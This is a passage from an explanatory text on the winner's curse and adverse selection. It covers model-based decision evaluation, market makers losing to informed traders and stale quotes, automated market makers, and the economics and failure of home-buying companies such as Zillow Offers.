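An agent that doesn't know μ or τ can get two independent estimates of each option's value, choose using the first set, and value its choice using the second. The errors in the second set didn't influence the choice, so if those estimates are unbiased for every option, they are also unbiased for the chosen one. Analysts often do this by splitting their data in two, fitting a model to each half, and using one model to choose and the other to evaluate the choice.

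### When an accurate model predicts gains that don't exist

Splitting the data fails if both models are wrong in the same places. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied analysts who fit a model to past data, use it to find a better way to make a decision, and then use a model to predict the improvement. They found 55 papers of this kind in *Management Science*. Of these, 53 relied on a model's predictions to measure the gain, and in 35 of those 53, the same fitted model had also chosen the decisions.

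The first example involves choosing a number between 0 and 1, which is easier to follow as a price. Suppose a shop can charge anything from $0 to $100, and every visitor buys at prices up to $99, so revenue per visitor equals the price. Above $99, fewer visitors buy, and revenue falls in a straight line to zero at $100. The shop has unlimited data from charging random prices across the whole range. It fits a straight line, starting from zero, to predict revenue from price.

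The best-fitting line predicts about 98.5 cents of revenue for each dollar of price. This is nearly right for every price below $99, and the line accounts for 96% of the variation in revenue. But the line keeps rising, so the shop sets a price of $100, expecting $98.50 per visitor, and earns nothing.

Charging prices at random did not prevent this, because the error comes from the shape of the line. Splitting the data does not reveal it either, since each half produces the same line and the second model repeats the first one's prediction. In general, if the true curve peaks at a height of y at the point t, the model overstates the result of its chosen decision by (1 + t)y/2. Its mean squared error is at most (1 − t)y²/3 when t is at least a half. As the peak moves closer to 1, the model therefore becomes more accurate on past data but overstates the result of its chosen decision by more.

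Such a sudden collapse is unusual, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, and a more flexible model would have fitted it. But they argue that models with many inputs can be wrong in far more places. An automated buyer that searches thousands of listings for the largest gap between estimated value and price will tend to find the kinds of item its model overvalues.

They also show that a model capable of representing the truth can fail in this way. Suppose a resettlement agency has sent nearly all refugees to town B and very few to town A. A refugee's job prospects actually depend only on a personal trait and are the same in both towns. With so few people in A, the data barely distinguish a trait that helps everywhere from one that helps only in B. Analysts usually penalize large coefficients to keep a model stable, and here the penalty splits the trait's effect equally between the two explanations.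 The model then wrongly predicts that people who score low on the trait would do better in A. The predicted gain from moving them there is about a fifth of the effect of one standard deviation of the trait, but they would gain nothing. Enough data from A would correct the error, but splitting the existing data would not, because both halves would have too few people from A.

To test a more realistic case, Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to 43 American locations. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could raise overall employment. A published method, trained on 33,000 simulated refugees, still predicted gains of around 60%. Teams studying real refugees had reported gains of 22% to 75% using similar methods. The simulation shows that the method would have predicted large gains whether or not they were real, but it does not show that the gains in those studies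 were false. After Bastani and colleagues privately shared their criticism, one of the teams produced new estimates that do not rely on a model's predictions.

Such estimates use past cases where the random assignment happened to match the new policy's choice, and give more weight to matches that were less likely. The shop, for instance, would look at visitors who had seen prices close to $100 and find almost no revenue. This method is unbiased if the analyst knows the probabilities of the past assignments, but it can be very noisy. With 43 locations, few refugees happen to have gone where the new policy would send them. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the danger is greatest with medium-sized data sets, which are large enough to make a model look accurate but too small to check its predicted gains directly.

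## Market makers: what informed traders and outdated quotes cost

A market maker, or dealer, has less choice about its trades than a bidder for houses or oil leases, who can decide which ones to bid on. It publishes a bid, the price at which it will buy, and a slightly higher ask, the price at which it will sell, and anyone may trade at either. If it buys from one customer and sells to the next, it earns the spread, the gap between the two prices. Programs now set nearly all such quotes in shares and currencies. A market maker that uses them loses money when customers have better information, and also when customers see a new price before the quote changes.

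### A quote as a free option

Suppose a share trades at $100, and a dealer offers to buy 1,000 shares at $99.95 or sell 1,000 at $100.05. If news lifts the price to $100.40 before the dealer changes its quote, anyone who has seen the news can buy at $100.05 and make $350. If the news is bad and the price falls to $99.60, they can sell to the dealer at $99.95 and also make $350. If the price moves by less than five cents, nobody can profit by trading with the dealer on the news.

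A financial option is a right to trade at a fixed price. People normally pay for options, but a dealer's quote gives everyone who sees it a free option to buy and a free option to sell. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this analysis to Thomas Copeland and Dan Galai (1983) and builds its own model on it. Like other options, these are worth more when prices are more volatile and when they last longer. A dealer can reduce the cost of giving away these options by widening its spread, by updating or withdrawing its quotes sooner, or by screening (refusing orders from traders who are likely to be better informed).

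### The break-even spread

The dealer recovers its losses to informed traders from customers who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985 that these losses create a spread even if the dealer has no other costs. In their model, competition narrows the spread until the dealer's earnings from uninformed customers just cover its losses to informed traders.

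For example, let an asset be worth either 99 or 101, with equal odds. A share θ (theta) of traders knows which, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the asset is worth 101, all the informed traders buy and so do half of the others, which makes the share of orders that are purchases θ + (1 − θ)/2, or (1 + θ)/2. If it is worth 99, only (1 − θ)/2 of orders are purchases. When a customer buys, the chance that the asset is worth 101 is therefore (1 + θ)/2, and its expected value is

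101 × (1 + θ)/2 + 99 × (1 − θ)/2 = 100 + θ.

The dealer loses money on average if it sells for less than 100 + θ or buys for more than 100 − θ, so its break-even quotes are 100 ± θ. Most bidders for Company T failed to make this calculation, which uses the other party's decision to trade as evidence about value.

With θ at 0.1, the dealer sells at 100.10 and buys at 99.90. Informed traders are a tenth of its customers and gain 0.90 each, which costs the dealer an average of 0.09 per trade. The other nine-tenths pay 0.10 each, which brings in 0.09. If θ rises to 0.3 and the dealer doesn't notice, it loses an average of 0.27 per trade to informed traders and earns 0.07 from everyone else, for a net loss of 0.20. In general, its average loss per trade is the true θ minus the θ it assumed.

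The dealer's estimate of the asset's value, 100, is still correct before each order arrives. Only the mix of customers has changed, so checking the dealer's value forecasts against outcomes wouldn't reveal the problem. If the dealer had instead assumed too many informed traders, its quotes would have been too wide, and it would have lost customers to rivals rather than losing money on trades.

A dealer that underestimates θ also learns too slowly from its own trades. If it assumes θ is 0.1, it raises its ask to about 100.20 after one customer buys. If θ is really 0.3, two purchases in a row imply an expected value of about 100.55, so the dealer loses about 0.35 on average if the next customer also buys.

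### Seeing the current price sooner

The informed traders in this example knew what the asset was worth, and the dealer could not have learned this by being faster. In the example of the $100 share, the traders only reacted sooner to public news. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attribute this second kind of loss to the way exchanges process orders.

When the price of American share-index futures jumps in Chicago, quotes on index funds and related shares around the world become outdated. Trading firms race to trade against those quotes before the dealers cancel them, a practice called sniping or latency arbitrage. Exchanges handle messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose ten equally fast firms see the jump at the same moment. One is the dealer, which tries to cancel its quote, and the other nine try to trade against it. The dealer's message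 has a one-in-ten chance of arriving first, so nine times out of ten the dealer has to trade at the outdated price.

Such opportunities exist because related prices don't move at exactly the same time. An earlier version of the paper, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), used exchange data accurate to the millisecond and found that correlations between markets hold at human timescales but disappear at very short ones. The firms that exploit these gaps spend heavily on microwave links and specialised hardware to be slightly faster than one another.

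A dealer too slow to win any race can still break even. In the ten-firm example, a fast firm that posts quotes avoids a tenth of the sniping losses but gives up its one-in-ten chance of the sniper's profit, so it needs the same spread as a slow dealer that avoids none of the losses. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, show that slow and fast dealers can both supply quotes at that spread. Ordinary customers pay for the races through the wider spread.

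### Counting the races

Sniping had been hard to measure because ordinary market data contain only the orders that succeed. When five firms try to trade against the same quote, the data show one trade and omit the four failed attempts. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include failed attempts to trade and to cancel. The records cover all the shares in the FTSE 350 index of large British companies over nine weeks in the autumn of 2015. They contain 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary of the study. The exchange recorded each message's arrival time to the nearest millionth of a second.

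Shares in the hundred largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. In the most common kind of race, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A program that needs a tenth of a second to change its quote takes at least 10,000 times as long as that margin. In about 4% of races, a message that arrived slightly later than a rival's won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

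The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races, measured against the market price one second later. But races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost investors about 0.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value they trade. The typical cost of trading in the sample, measured by the effective spread, was just over 3 basis points, so they calculate that eliminating the races would make trading 17% cheaper.

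The six most active firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the taking in races but had posted only 42% of the available quotes, so much of the money went from other firms to these six. Aquilina and colleagues' estimate of $5 billion a year for share markets worldwide is much less certain than the London figures because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange.

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with batch auctions held, for example, every tenth of a second. Everyone who saw the news within that interval would then compete on price, and being a few millionths of a second faster would rarely matter. *Discrete or continuous trading?* argues that batch auctions don't necessarily make trading cheaper, because a quote still goes stale if the auction clears before the dealer has processed the news. In its model, they can widen spreads unless they are very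 frequent or very infrequent.

### A dealer that cannot update itself

An automated market maker on a blockchain can't cancel a quote, which even the slowest dealer in London could eventually do. It is a program that holds a pool of two currencies and trades one for the other by formula. Members of the public deposit the currencies and share the trading fees. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) examines a common design in which nobody, not even the creator, can change the code after its release. The pool's price changes only when someone trades with it.

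A constant-product pool accepts any trade that leaves the product of its two holdings unchanged. If a pool holds 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and $20,000 in digital dollars, that product is 10 × 20,000 = 200,000. For small trades, the price equals the ratio of the holdings, or $2,000 per ether.

If ether now rises 5% to $2,100 on the large exchanges, arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, buy ether from the pool until the pool's price is also $2,100. The pool then holds about 9.76 ether and $20,494. The arbitrageurs have paid $494 for ether worth $506, so the pool's depositors have $12 less than if they had sold the same ether at the market price.

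The same steps give a general formula. For a small proportional price change δ, the pool sells about δ/2 of its ether. It sells at prices between the old one and the new one, so on average it gets δ/2 too little for each unit. Its loss is δ/2 × δ/2, or δ²/4, of the value of its ether. Ether makes up half of the pool, so this is δ²/8 of the whole pool.

Price falls cost as much as rises, because the change is squared. Over a day, the squared changes add up on average to the variance σ², where σ now stands for the volatility of the asset's price rather than the spread of an appraiser's errors. (The two are closely related here, since the error in an outdated quote is just the price change since the last update.) The pool therefore loses

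σ²/8 of its value per unit of time.

At a daily volatility of 5%, that is 0.05²/8, or about 0.03% a day. If the volatility lasted all year, the total would be about 11% of the pool, and fees would have to cover that before depositors made any profit from market making. The loss is smaller if one asset makes up most of the pool. Ko and Jeong (2026), in *Partially Active Automated Market Makers*, give the rate for a pool with a share w in the volatile asset as σ²w(1 − w)/2, which equals σ²/8 when w is a half. They also cite an estimate that arbitrageurs made over $230 million from such pools between August 2023 and March 2025.

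Milionis and colleagues call this cost loss-versus-rebalancing, because they compare the pool with a portfolio that makes the same trades at market prices. Comparing the pool with its starting holdings can hide the loss. If ether falls back to $2,000, arbitrageurs sell back what they bought and the pool again holds 10 ether and $20,000, but the arbitrageurs have made $24 over the two moves. The depositors could have made that money by selling 0.24 ether at $2,100 and buying it back at $2,000.

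Depositors would struggle to find this cost in their overall returns. In one of the main pools on the trading platform Uniswap, Milionis and colleagues found that changes in ether's price caused 99.991% of the variance in depositors' returns. Fees and losses to arbitrageurs caused the rest. They calculate that an analyst using the raw returns would need over 11,000 times as much data to study those fees and losses as precisely as one who removed the effect of ether's price changes. A buyer of goods for resale has the same difficulty if general price movements are much larger than its profit on individual deals.

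The σ²/8 formula assumes that arbitrageurs pay no fees and can trade at any moment. On Ethereum they can trade only when the network adds a new block of transactions, about every 12 seconds, and the trade pays only if the price gap exceeds the pool's fee. Ghasemlu (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Fees for Automated Market Makers*, uses a later result by Milionis and others, in which the share of the loss that remains is approximately

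1/(1 + f√(2λ)/σ),

where f is the fee and λ (lambda) is the number of blocks per day. At 5% volatility and 7,200 blocks a day, a fee of 0.3% leaves about 12% of the original loss, and a fee of 0.05% leaves about 45%. Blocks every second would lower these figures to 4% and 19%.

A fixed fee can become outdated when volatility changes. If volatility doubles to 10%, σ² quadruples, and the share of the loss that remains after a 0.3% fee rises from 12% to 22%. The depositors then lose about seven times as much. Ghasemlu shows that the most profitable fee rises with volatility. Some newer pools can adjust their fees in this way.

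### Trading delay against screening

This kind of pool must fill every order that follows its formula. A private dealer on the same blockchain can refuse orders, so it might make up for slow updates by turning away informed traders. Adadurov and colleagues calculated how many it would have to turn away.

In their model, s is the half-spread, the distance from the middle of the dealer's quotes to its bid or ask. A share θ of orders comes from informed traders, and the dealer manages to refuse a share η (eta) of those. It breaks even when

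(1 − θ)s = θ(1 − η)A(s).

The left side of the equation is what uninformed customers pay. On the right, A(s) is the average amount by which the price change since the last update exceeds s. Changes smaller than s count as zero because informed traders don't trade on them. In the earlier example, the price always moved by 1 from the centre, so A(s) was 1 − s. With no screening, the equation gives s = θ, as before.

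A dealer that updates every 12 seconds has a larger A(s) than one that updates every second, because the price has more time to move. To match the spread of a faster dealer that does no screening, it must refuse enough informed orders to bring its losses down to the faster dealer's level. The share it must refuse is

1 − A₁(s)/A₁₂(s),

where the subscripts are the update intervals in seconds and s is the faster dealer's half-spread. If informed traders are rare, s is close to zero, and each A(s) is close to the average size of the price change over that interval.

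If prices moved in many small independent steps, as in the Gaussian (bell-curve) model, some of the steps in a 12-second interval would cancel out. The average size of the price change would grow with the square root of time, so it would be about 3.5 times as large over 12 seconds as over one. The slower dealer would then have to refuse 1 − 1/√12, or 71.1%, of informed orders.

Adadurov and colleagues compared this with the price of ether on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, for every second from 1 June to 29 August 2026. The price did not change in 73% of seconds, and when it moved, it typically jumped by about twenty times the smallest possible step. The average change was 0.292 basis points over one second and 1.880 over 12 seconds, 6.4 times as large. The slower dealer must therefore refuse 84.5% of informed orders.

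When price jumps are rare, the dealer has to refuse a larger share of informed orders because fewer moves cancel one another. In the extreme case of exactly one jump of fixed size every 12 seconds, the average price change over 12 seconds would be 12 times the average over one second, and the dealer would have to refuse 92% of informed orders. The Gaussian model errs mainly by overstating the faster dealer's losses, since it predicts an average one-second change more than twice the real one. About 3 points of the 13-point difference come instead from the price's slight tendency to keep moving in the same direction.

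The 84.5% figure comes from Binance prices alone, so it doesn't depend on behavior in the pools. It also barely depends on θ, the share of informed traders, which the data could not determine. The required share stays between 84.5% and 85.2% for any θ up to 0.257, the tightest upper limit that Adadurov and colleagues found, and reaches 90.9% when θ is 0.9. However, these are proportions of a small cost. When θ is 0.1, a dealer that updates every 12 seconds and doesn't screen traders needs a half-spread of 0.19 basis points, or $1.90 on a $100,000 trade. When θ is 0.5, it needs $11.50 on the same trade.

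One study examined 1.7 million trades to see whether traders exploit outdated quotes. The trades came from four Uniswap pools that exchange ether for digital dollars and charge fees of 1 to 30 basis points. When ether had moved by more than 10 basis points in the past minute, traders who followed the trend got prices averaging about 0.9 basis points better than Binance's midpoint, even after the pool's fee. Those who traded against the trend got prices averaging about 3.5 basis points worse than the midpoint. Trend followers got better prices than those who traded against the trend in all four pools.

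Over the five seconds after these trades, the Binance price moved no further in the trend-followers' favour than in the other traders'. The trend-followers had gained by seeing the current price before the pool adjusted, and showed no sign of knowing where it would go next. A dealer that checked only how prices moved after its trades would have missed this loss, because the price it traded at was already out of date.

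Occasionally, the computer whose turn it is to add a block fails to do so, and the pools' quotes stand for 24 or 36 seconds instead of 12, for reasons unrelated to the market. Using these missed blocks as a natural experiment, Adadurov and colleagues estimate that doubling the time since a pool's last update increases the price change it has missed by about 37%. A square-root rule implies 41%, so the rule seems to work reasonably well for intervals this long, even though it fails between one second and 12.

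A dealer can protect itself against a price movement it can predict by moving both quotes in advance, without widening its spread, just as a buyer can change its margin to offset a known bias. Moving the quotes would have helped little here, because even in the trending periods the predictable part of the next 12 seconds' movement averaged only about 0.1 basis points.

The comparison makes screening look easier than it would be, because it assumes that screening costs nothing, never turns away an uninformed customer, and catches informed traders regardless of how much they stand to gain. On the other hand, it holds the mix of traders fixed when updates become faster, although five of the researchers had earlier found in simulations that one-second updates would greatly increase the number of arbitrage trades. Six of the seven researchers are at nuconstruct, and the seventh is at the University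 of Wisconsin–Madison.

If two dealers are equally fast, screening out informed orders always lowers the half-spread, but by a smaller percentage than the share of informed orders refused. When both update every second and θ is 0.71, refusing a quarter of informed orders lowers the half-spread by about 18%, from 0.454 to 0.370 basis points. The reduction is less than a quarter because a narrower spread makes smaller price moves worth exploiting.

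### Reading a dealer's position from its quotes

Dealers can also reveal information through their quotes. Suppose a currency dealer normally buys euros at $1.0999 and sells them at $1.1001. After several customers sell to it, the dealer holds more euros than it wants, so it lowers both quotes by $0.0001 to attract buyers and discourage sellers. Traders who compare its quotes with the rest of the market can infer that it wants to sell euros. They may sell euros first, which pushes the price down while the dealer still holds them.

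*Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* (Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues, 2025) uses "price reading" to mean exploiting the shifts in a dealer's quotes, and calls the traders who do it "skew sniffers". In its model, the market price drifts in the direction the dealer has shifted its quotes, at a speed that depends on which customers see them. The dealer's cost is that drift multiplied by its holdings. A dealer that ignores the drift will shift its quotes too far, particularly when it holds a lot and most needs to sell. It can protect itself by making smaller shifts, or by showing different quotes to customers who are likely to exploit the shifts.

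In the same model, some customers may be informed, and the price a customer accepts is evidence of what they know. Few people will buy at an ask that looks too high. Someone who does may have private information, or may have noticed that the dealer's estimate of the market price is out of date. On average, the price moves further against the dealer after such a trade than after one at an ordinary price. A wide spread therefore reduces the number of informed trades, but those that remain can still harm the dealer, much as a wide margin fails to protect a buyer whose valuation errors have fat tails.

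Barzykin and colleagues, one of whom works at HSBC, derive corrections to a dealer's quotes that are accurate only when these effects are small. They don't estimate how large the effects are in a real market. Dealers would have to measure the effects from their own records, separately for each customer group.

### When more informed traders help the dealer

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a dealer always needs a wider spread when more of its customers are informed. *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026) found that informed trading hurt simulated dealers most when the market as a whole was poorly informed.

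In a simulated market, four dealer programs learned by trial and error to set quotes. The programs differed in how strongly their training penalised them for holding a large position, and two of them received a noisy signal of the asset's true value, which moved at random. Customers' orders arrived in bursts, and informed customers' orders tended to push the price towards the true value. The trained dealers then traded in 400 test runs at each level of informedness.

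When volatility was low and only 1% of the order flow was informed, the four dealers together lost an average of 1.2 units of wealth per run. They made 4.5 when 5% of the flow was informed and 14.9 when 90% was. Results varied widely between runs. The pattern was much less regular at higher volatility, where the dealers lost 8.0 at 1%, made only 2.7 at 99%, and made 12.8 at 100%.

In one run with 1% informed flow, the price stayed above the asset's true value for almost half the run and then fell sharply, leaving dealers with positions they could close only at a loss. With 95% informed flow, the price stayed within one or two minimum price steps of the true value. The dealers' average spreads hardly varied with the informed share, so their higher profits with more informed flow came from a price that stayed closer to the true value, not from charging customers more.

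Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin contrast this with an earlier model by Barucci and colleagues (2025), in which dealers set their quotes around a price determined elsewhere. Informed customers couldn't improve that price, so dealers did worse when a larger share of their customers were informed. The contrast suggests that an agent taking its prices from a large outside market, like a cryptocurrency dealer that follows Binance, should expect a larger share of informed customers to cost it money. An agent in a thin market has more to gain from informed customers, because it depends on their trades to keep the price accurate.

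Whether dealers can profit from informed customers also depends on how "informed" is defined. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, informed traders always profit at the dealer's expense, and the dealer could earn nothing if every trader were informed. In the simulation, dealers could make money even when all of the order flow was informed, because informed customers favor buying or selling only to the extent that the price is wrong. When the price is right, they buy and sell at random like everyone else and pay the spread.

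In further tests, the informed share and the volatility changed partway through a run, sometimes without the dealers knowing. The dealers' combined profit still tended to rise with the informed share. The link was weak only in the most irregular test, where the number and timing of the changes were random and unknown to the dealers. In nearly all of these tests, the dealers as a group lost money when there were no informed customers, so adverse selection can't explain those losses. A likelier cause is that nobody's orders were pulling the price back towards the asset's true value.

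## Home-buying companies: Zillow Offers and Opendoor

Companies that make instant cash offers for houses, known as instant buyers or iBuyers, are also dealers, but they can't resell within seconds as a currency dealer can. They typically own each house for about three months, while prices move and hidden faults emerge. *The Impact of iBuying is About More Than Just Racial Disparities* (Slaughter, Brown and Weber, 2024) describes them as using proprietary valuation models to buy homes directly from individuals. iBuyers entered the American market in 2014. Zillow, which runs the country's most visited property website, followed in 2018 and announced its exit in 2021 after heavy losses, while Opendoor, the largest instant buyer of the 2010s, stayed in the business.

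### From the offer to the resale

According to *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), an article from Stanford's business school, a homeowner answers a few questions on a website or app and gets a cash offer in about 24 hours. The company bases the offer on an automated valuation model, which estimates a price from recorded features such as floor area, age, lot size and location. If the owner accepts, the company quickly inspects the house and buys it. It then does light repairs, advertises the empty house through ordinary agents and waits for a buyer.

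An owner who sells to a home-buying company gets a fast, certain sale. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found that houses listed in the usual way took an average of 91 days to sell in the cities it examined, excluding listings that never led to a sale. Most families can't afford to own two houses at once, so they have to sell the old one before buying the next. Someone starting a job in another city may accept a lower price to avoid the wait.

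The company gives up information in return for that speed. A model can't easily account for a view, a smell of damp or a neighbor's neglected garden, and a quick inspection may miss them. The owner knows about them from living there and so, like Company T's managers, knows more than the bidder.

### Evidence from deeds records

Buchak and three other economists collected deeds and listings from Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta, for 2013 to 2018. To find sales involving Opendoor, Offerpad, Knock, Zillow and Redfin, they searched the deeds for the companies' legal names, such as "OD ARIZONA D LLC" for Opendoor. They found about 6,000 purchases and 7,400 resales. In Phoenix, where the companies were most active, their share of all sales rose from about 1% in 2015 to about 6% in 2018.

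According to the study's July 2022 draft, instant buyers resold houses for about 5% more than they paid. Most of this gross spread came from buying cheaply. For similar houses in the same zip code and quarter, they paid 3.6% less than other buyers (about $9,000 on an average house) and resold for 1.6% more than other sellers (about $4,000).

The houses may have been cheap because they had faults that don't appear in the records. Buchak and colleagues reply that such faults would have lowered the resale price too, yet the houses resold at a premium. They also found that instant buyers' listings were less likely than ordinary ones to mention renovation. This evidence is good but incomplete, because they searched for the words "renovation", "refurbish" and "remodel", and a company that replaces a carpet and repairs a leak might use none of them. If minor repairs raised the resale prices, part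 of the discount compensated for defects and part of the spread paid for fixing them.

The 5% also leaves out fees. Matvos, Buchak and colleagues (2021) describe these in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, a set of conference slides on the same study. In an ordinary sale the seller pays about 6%, split between the two sides' agents. Someone selling to an instant buyer pays the company 6% to 7% instead, and the company pays the usual 6% when it resells.

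Suppose a company buys a house for $250,000, charges the seller a 7% fee and resells the house for 5% more. It makes $12,500 from the higher price and $17,500 from the fee, but agents take $15,750 of the resale price. That leaves $14,250, or 5.7% of the purchase price, to cover repairs, interest, property tax and staff. Without the fee, the company would be $3,250 short before paying for any of those.

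The 3.6% also differs from the seller's discount, d, in the acceptance model. It is the average discount on completed purchases, after the company's valuation errors have reduced it. Owners who gave up 3.6% on average would have accepted somewhat lower prices if they had to, so their average d was at least 3.6%.

Buchak and colleagues tested how well a hedonic formula, which treats a house's price as the sum of the values of its features, could reproduce the prices. Adjusted for each zip code and quarter, the formula explained over 80% of the variation in prices when an instant buyer was involved and 68% in other sales. They conclude that ordinary buyers use information that the companies' models lack, and that sellers probably have it too.

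The kind of houses involved may explain some of this gap. Instant buyers preferred fairly new houses on modest lots, mostly priced between $100,000 and $250,000, and a formula should predict the prices of such houses well no matter who buys them. The fit is therefore stronger evidence that the companies priced by formula than of how much they missed.

The companies' choice of houses is better evidence that they feared adverse selection. Buchak and colleagues fitted a pricing formula to sales from 2006 to 2012, before the companies existed, and identified the features that went with large errors. Large lots, for example, are hard to value because some offer room to build and others don't. They then checked what the companies bought from 2013 onwards and found no purchases in the hardest-to-price quarter of houses. A rise of 10 percentage points in a house's predicted pricing error lowered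 the chance that one of the companies bought it by 0.79 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 0.60% over the whole period.

The companies earned less on the harder-to-price houses they did buy, as the acceptance model predicts for a larger error spread, σ. They also avoided houses that were slow to sell, including all those with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months, even though the owners of such houses have the most to gain from an instant offer.

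The study will appear in the *Journal of Political Economy*. In the abstract of the latest version, Buchak and colleagues report a "positive gross spread" without giving the 5% figure, and they extend the model to other durable goods. Cars are more alike than houses, easier to price, and easy to move to buyers, which may explain why car dealers have long been common. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the four economists, puts the purchase discount at 3% rather than 3.6% in an article for Columbia Business School. The central finding in both versions is that instant buying works for houses that are easy to value and quick to sell.

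### Speed, accuracy and the state of the market

All the data come from years of generally steady or rising prices, and they can't show what would have happened if the companies had been slower or less accurate. To estimate that, Buchak and colleagues built a housing market model and adjusted it to match the 2018 data.

In the model, owners sometimes need to move. Half of them are impatient, perhaps because of a new job, and the other half can wait. Each can list the house or sell it to an instant buyer, which completes the purchase in 15 days. About 11% of houses need repairs that the owner knows about. The instant buyer bases its offer on only an imperfect signal of whether the house is good or bad. An ordinary buyer has time for a full inspection and finds any defects.

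Speed is essential to the instant buyer. If it takes 90 days to complete a purchase, its market share falls from about 5% to roughly zero, because owners can do as well by listing their homes. Adding just ten days cuts its share to below 1%.

The signal's accuracy matters nearly as much. If the signal becomes worthless, the company has to offer the same price for good and bad houses, and its share falls to just over 1%. Some trade continues, unlike in Akerlof's market, because impatient owners will accept a low price even for a good house.

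A small error is enough to cause this damage. To match the data, Buchak and colleagues set the hidden repair cost at only $1,490, on houses worth around $250,000. In his account of the newer version, Piskorski writes that a valuation error of just over 5% of a home's value is enough to make an instant buyer's market share collapse. That error is close to the whole gross spread.

Slow markets hurt instant buyers because their houses stand empty for longer. Nobody gets the use of an empty house, and a roof can leak for weeks before anyone notices. If a company could avoid this by renting out its houses while trying to sell them, its market share would rise to about 14%. Even with perfect technology, its share would reach only 20%.

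Instant buyers do even worse in very fast markets. When the typical listed house sells in 30 days, a 15-day purchase saves the owner little time, so few owners will accept a discount for it. The instant buyer's share falls almost to zero, and about 80% of the few houses it buys after a good signal need repairs. In the acceptance model, d has shrunk, and most of the owners who still accept are those whose houses the company has overvalued.

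Buchak and colleagues tested their model against data they had not used to build it. The model predicted fairly accurately how strongly house prices would respond to the arrival of instant buyers, at 1.6 compared with an estimate of 1.4 from real sales. But it predicted that the chance of selling within two weeks would rise by 0.14%, about one-eleventh of the 1.57% estimated from real sales. The exact market shares therefore deserve less confidence than the direction of each effect.

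### Zillow Offers in 2021

Zillow Offers grew quickly in 2021. It sold $1.17 billion worth of homes in the third quarter, up from $186 million in the same quarter of 2020 (Zillow Group, 2021). When Zillow Group published these results on 2 November, it also said it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

Zillow had reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought houses during the quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought. Zillow had presumably already agreed to buy many of these homes, since a company would hardly choose to buy houses at a known loss. An exchange dealer can cancel an outdated quote before the next trade, but Zillow agreed on prices weeks before it completed the purchases, and its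 estimates of the homes' value fell in the meantime.

The two sums total as much as $569 million, or about $30,000 per home according to Kiger, which implies roughly 19,000 homes. The whole venture lost nearly $900 million by Piskorski's account.

Chief executive Rich Barton blamed the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated". He also said that expanding the business further would make Zillow's earnings too volatile. Zillow also reported that it lacked the capacity to renovate and resell homes fast enough. This pushed some sales into the next quarter and left revenue for the homes division more than $260 million below the midpoint of its forecast range.

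The write-down accounts for most of the quarter's loss. The homes division lost $422 million before tax and would have lost about $118 million without the write-down, as much as it had lost in the first two quarters of the year combined. It had also lost $254 million in the first nine months of 2020. Better price forecasts would have prevented the worst of the 2021 losses, but the business would still have needed higher margins or lower costs to make a profit.

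House prices were rising in most American markets in 2021, but an instant buyer can lose money even in a rising market because it bases its offers on what it expects houses to sell for several months later. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 today and the company expects its value to rise by 6% before resale. If the value rises by only 2%, the company has overestimated the resale price by $16,000, which would use up most of a 5% spread.

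### What the investors alleged

Shareholders sued Zillow, alleging that it had misled them about Zillow Offers. They alleged that managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7% to meet home-purchase targets, in an effort called "Project Ketchup".

On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's challenge to the shareholders' right to sue as a class. Zillow then agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, according to *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 28 October 2026). A court must still approve the deal. The settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true, and the Supreme Court's refusal concerned only whether the shareholders could sue as a class.

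Amit Seru, another of the four economists behind the housing study, gave Kiger a similar account in 2021. He said Zillow had entered the market late and tried to win share by buying unusual houses, trusting its model to value them. He said it also began bidding more for standard houses than its model predicted they were worth, to compete with ordinary sales. The article gives no evidence for this beyond Seru's word.

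If offers did rise by 7%, the acceptance model gives an idea of the effect. In its base case, with items worth $100, half of the sellers accept and the buyer makes $1.00 on each purchase. If managers add $7 to every offer, the acceptance rate rises to 92% and the buyer loses $2.80 on each purchase. Per 100 offers, a gain of $51 becomes a loss of about $258. A manager with a target for the number of purchases would at first see only the increase in purchases, because the losses appear months later, when the houses sell.

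The formula gives the same result if nobody changes the offers but the model overvalues everything by $7, because the offers, sellers and losses are the same. So purchase and resale prices alone can't show whether Zillow's model failed or its managers overruled it.

### Rival explanations and how to test them

Four explanations for Zillow's losses are in circulation, and each would leave a different pattern in the right records.

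| Explanation | Where the losses should fall | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Seller selection | Homes whose owners accepted, while the model undervalued those whose owners refused | Later sale prices of every home that received an offer |
| Failed price forecasts | All homes valued in the same place and month, with errors in the same direction on average | The model's forecasts, compared with those sale prices |
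| Human override | Homes for which the offer was higher than the model alone would have produced | The original estimates and every later adjustment |
| Renovation delays | Homes that waited longest for repairs | Dates of purchase, repair, listing and resale |

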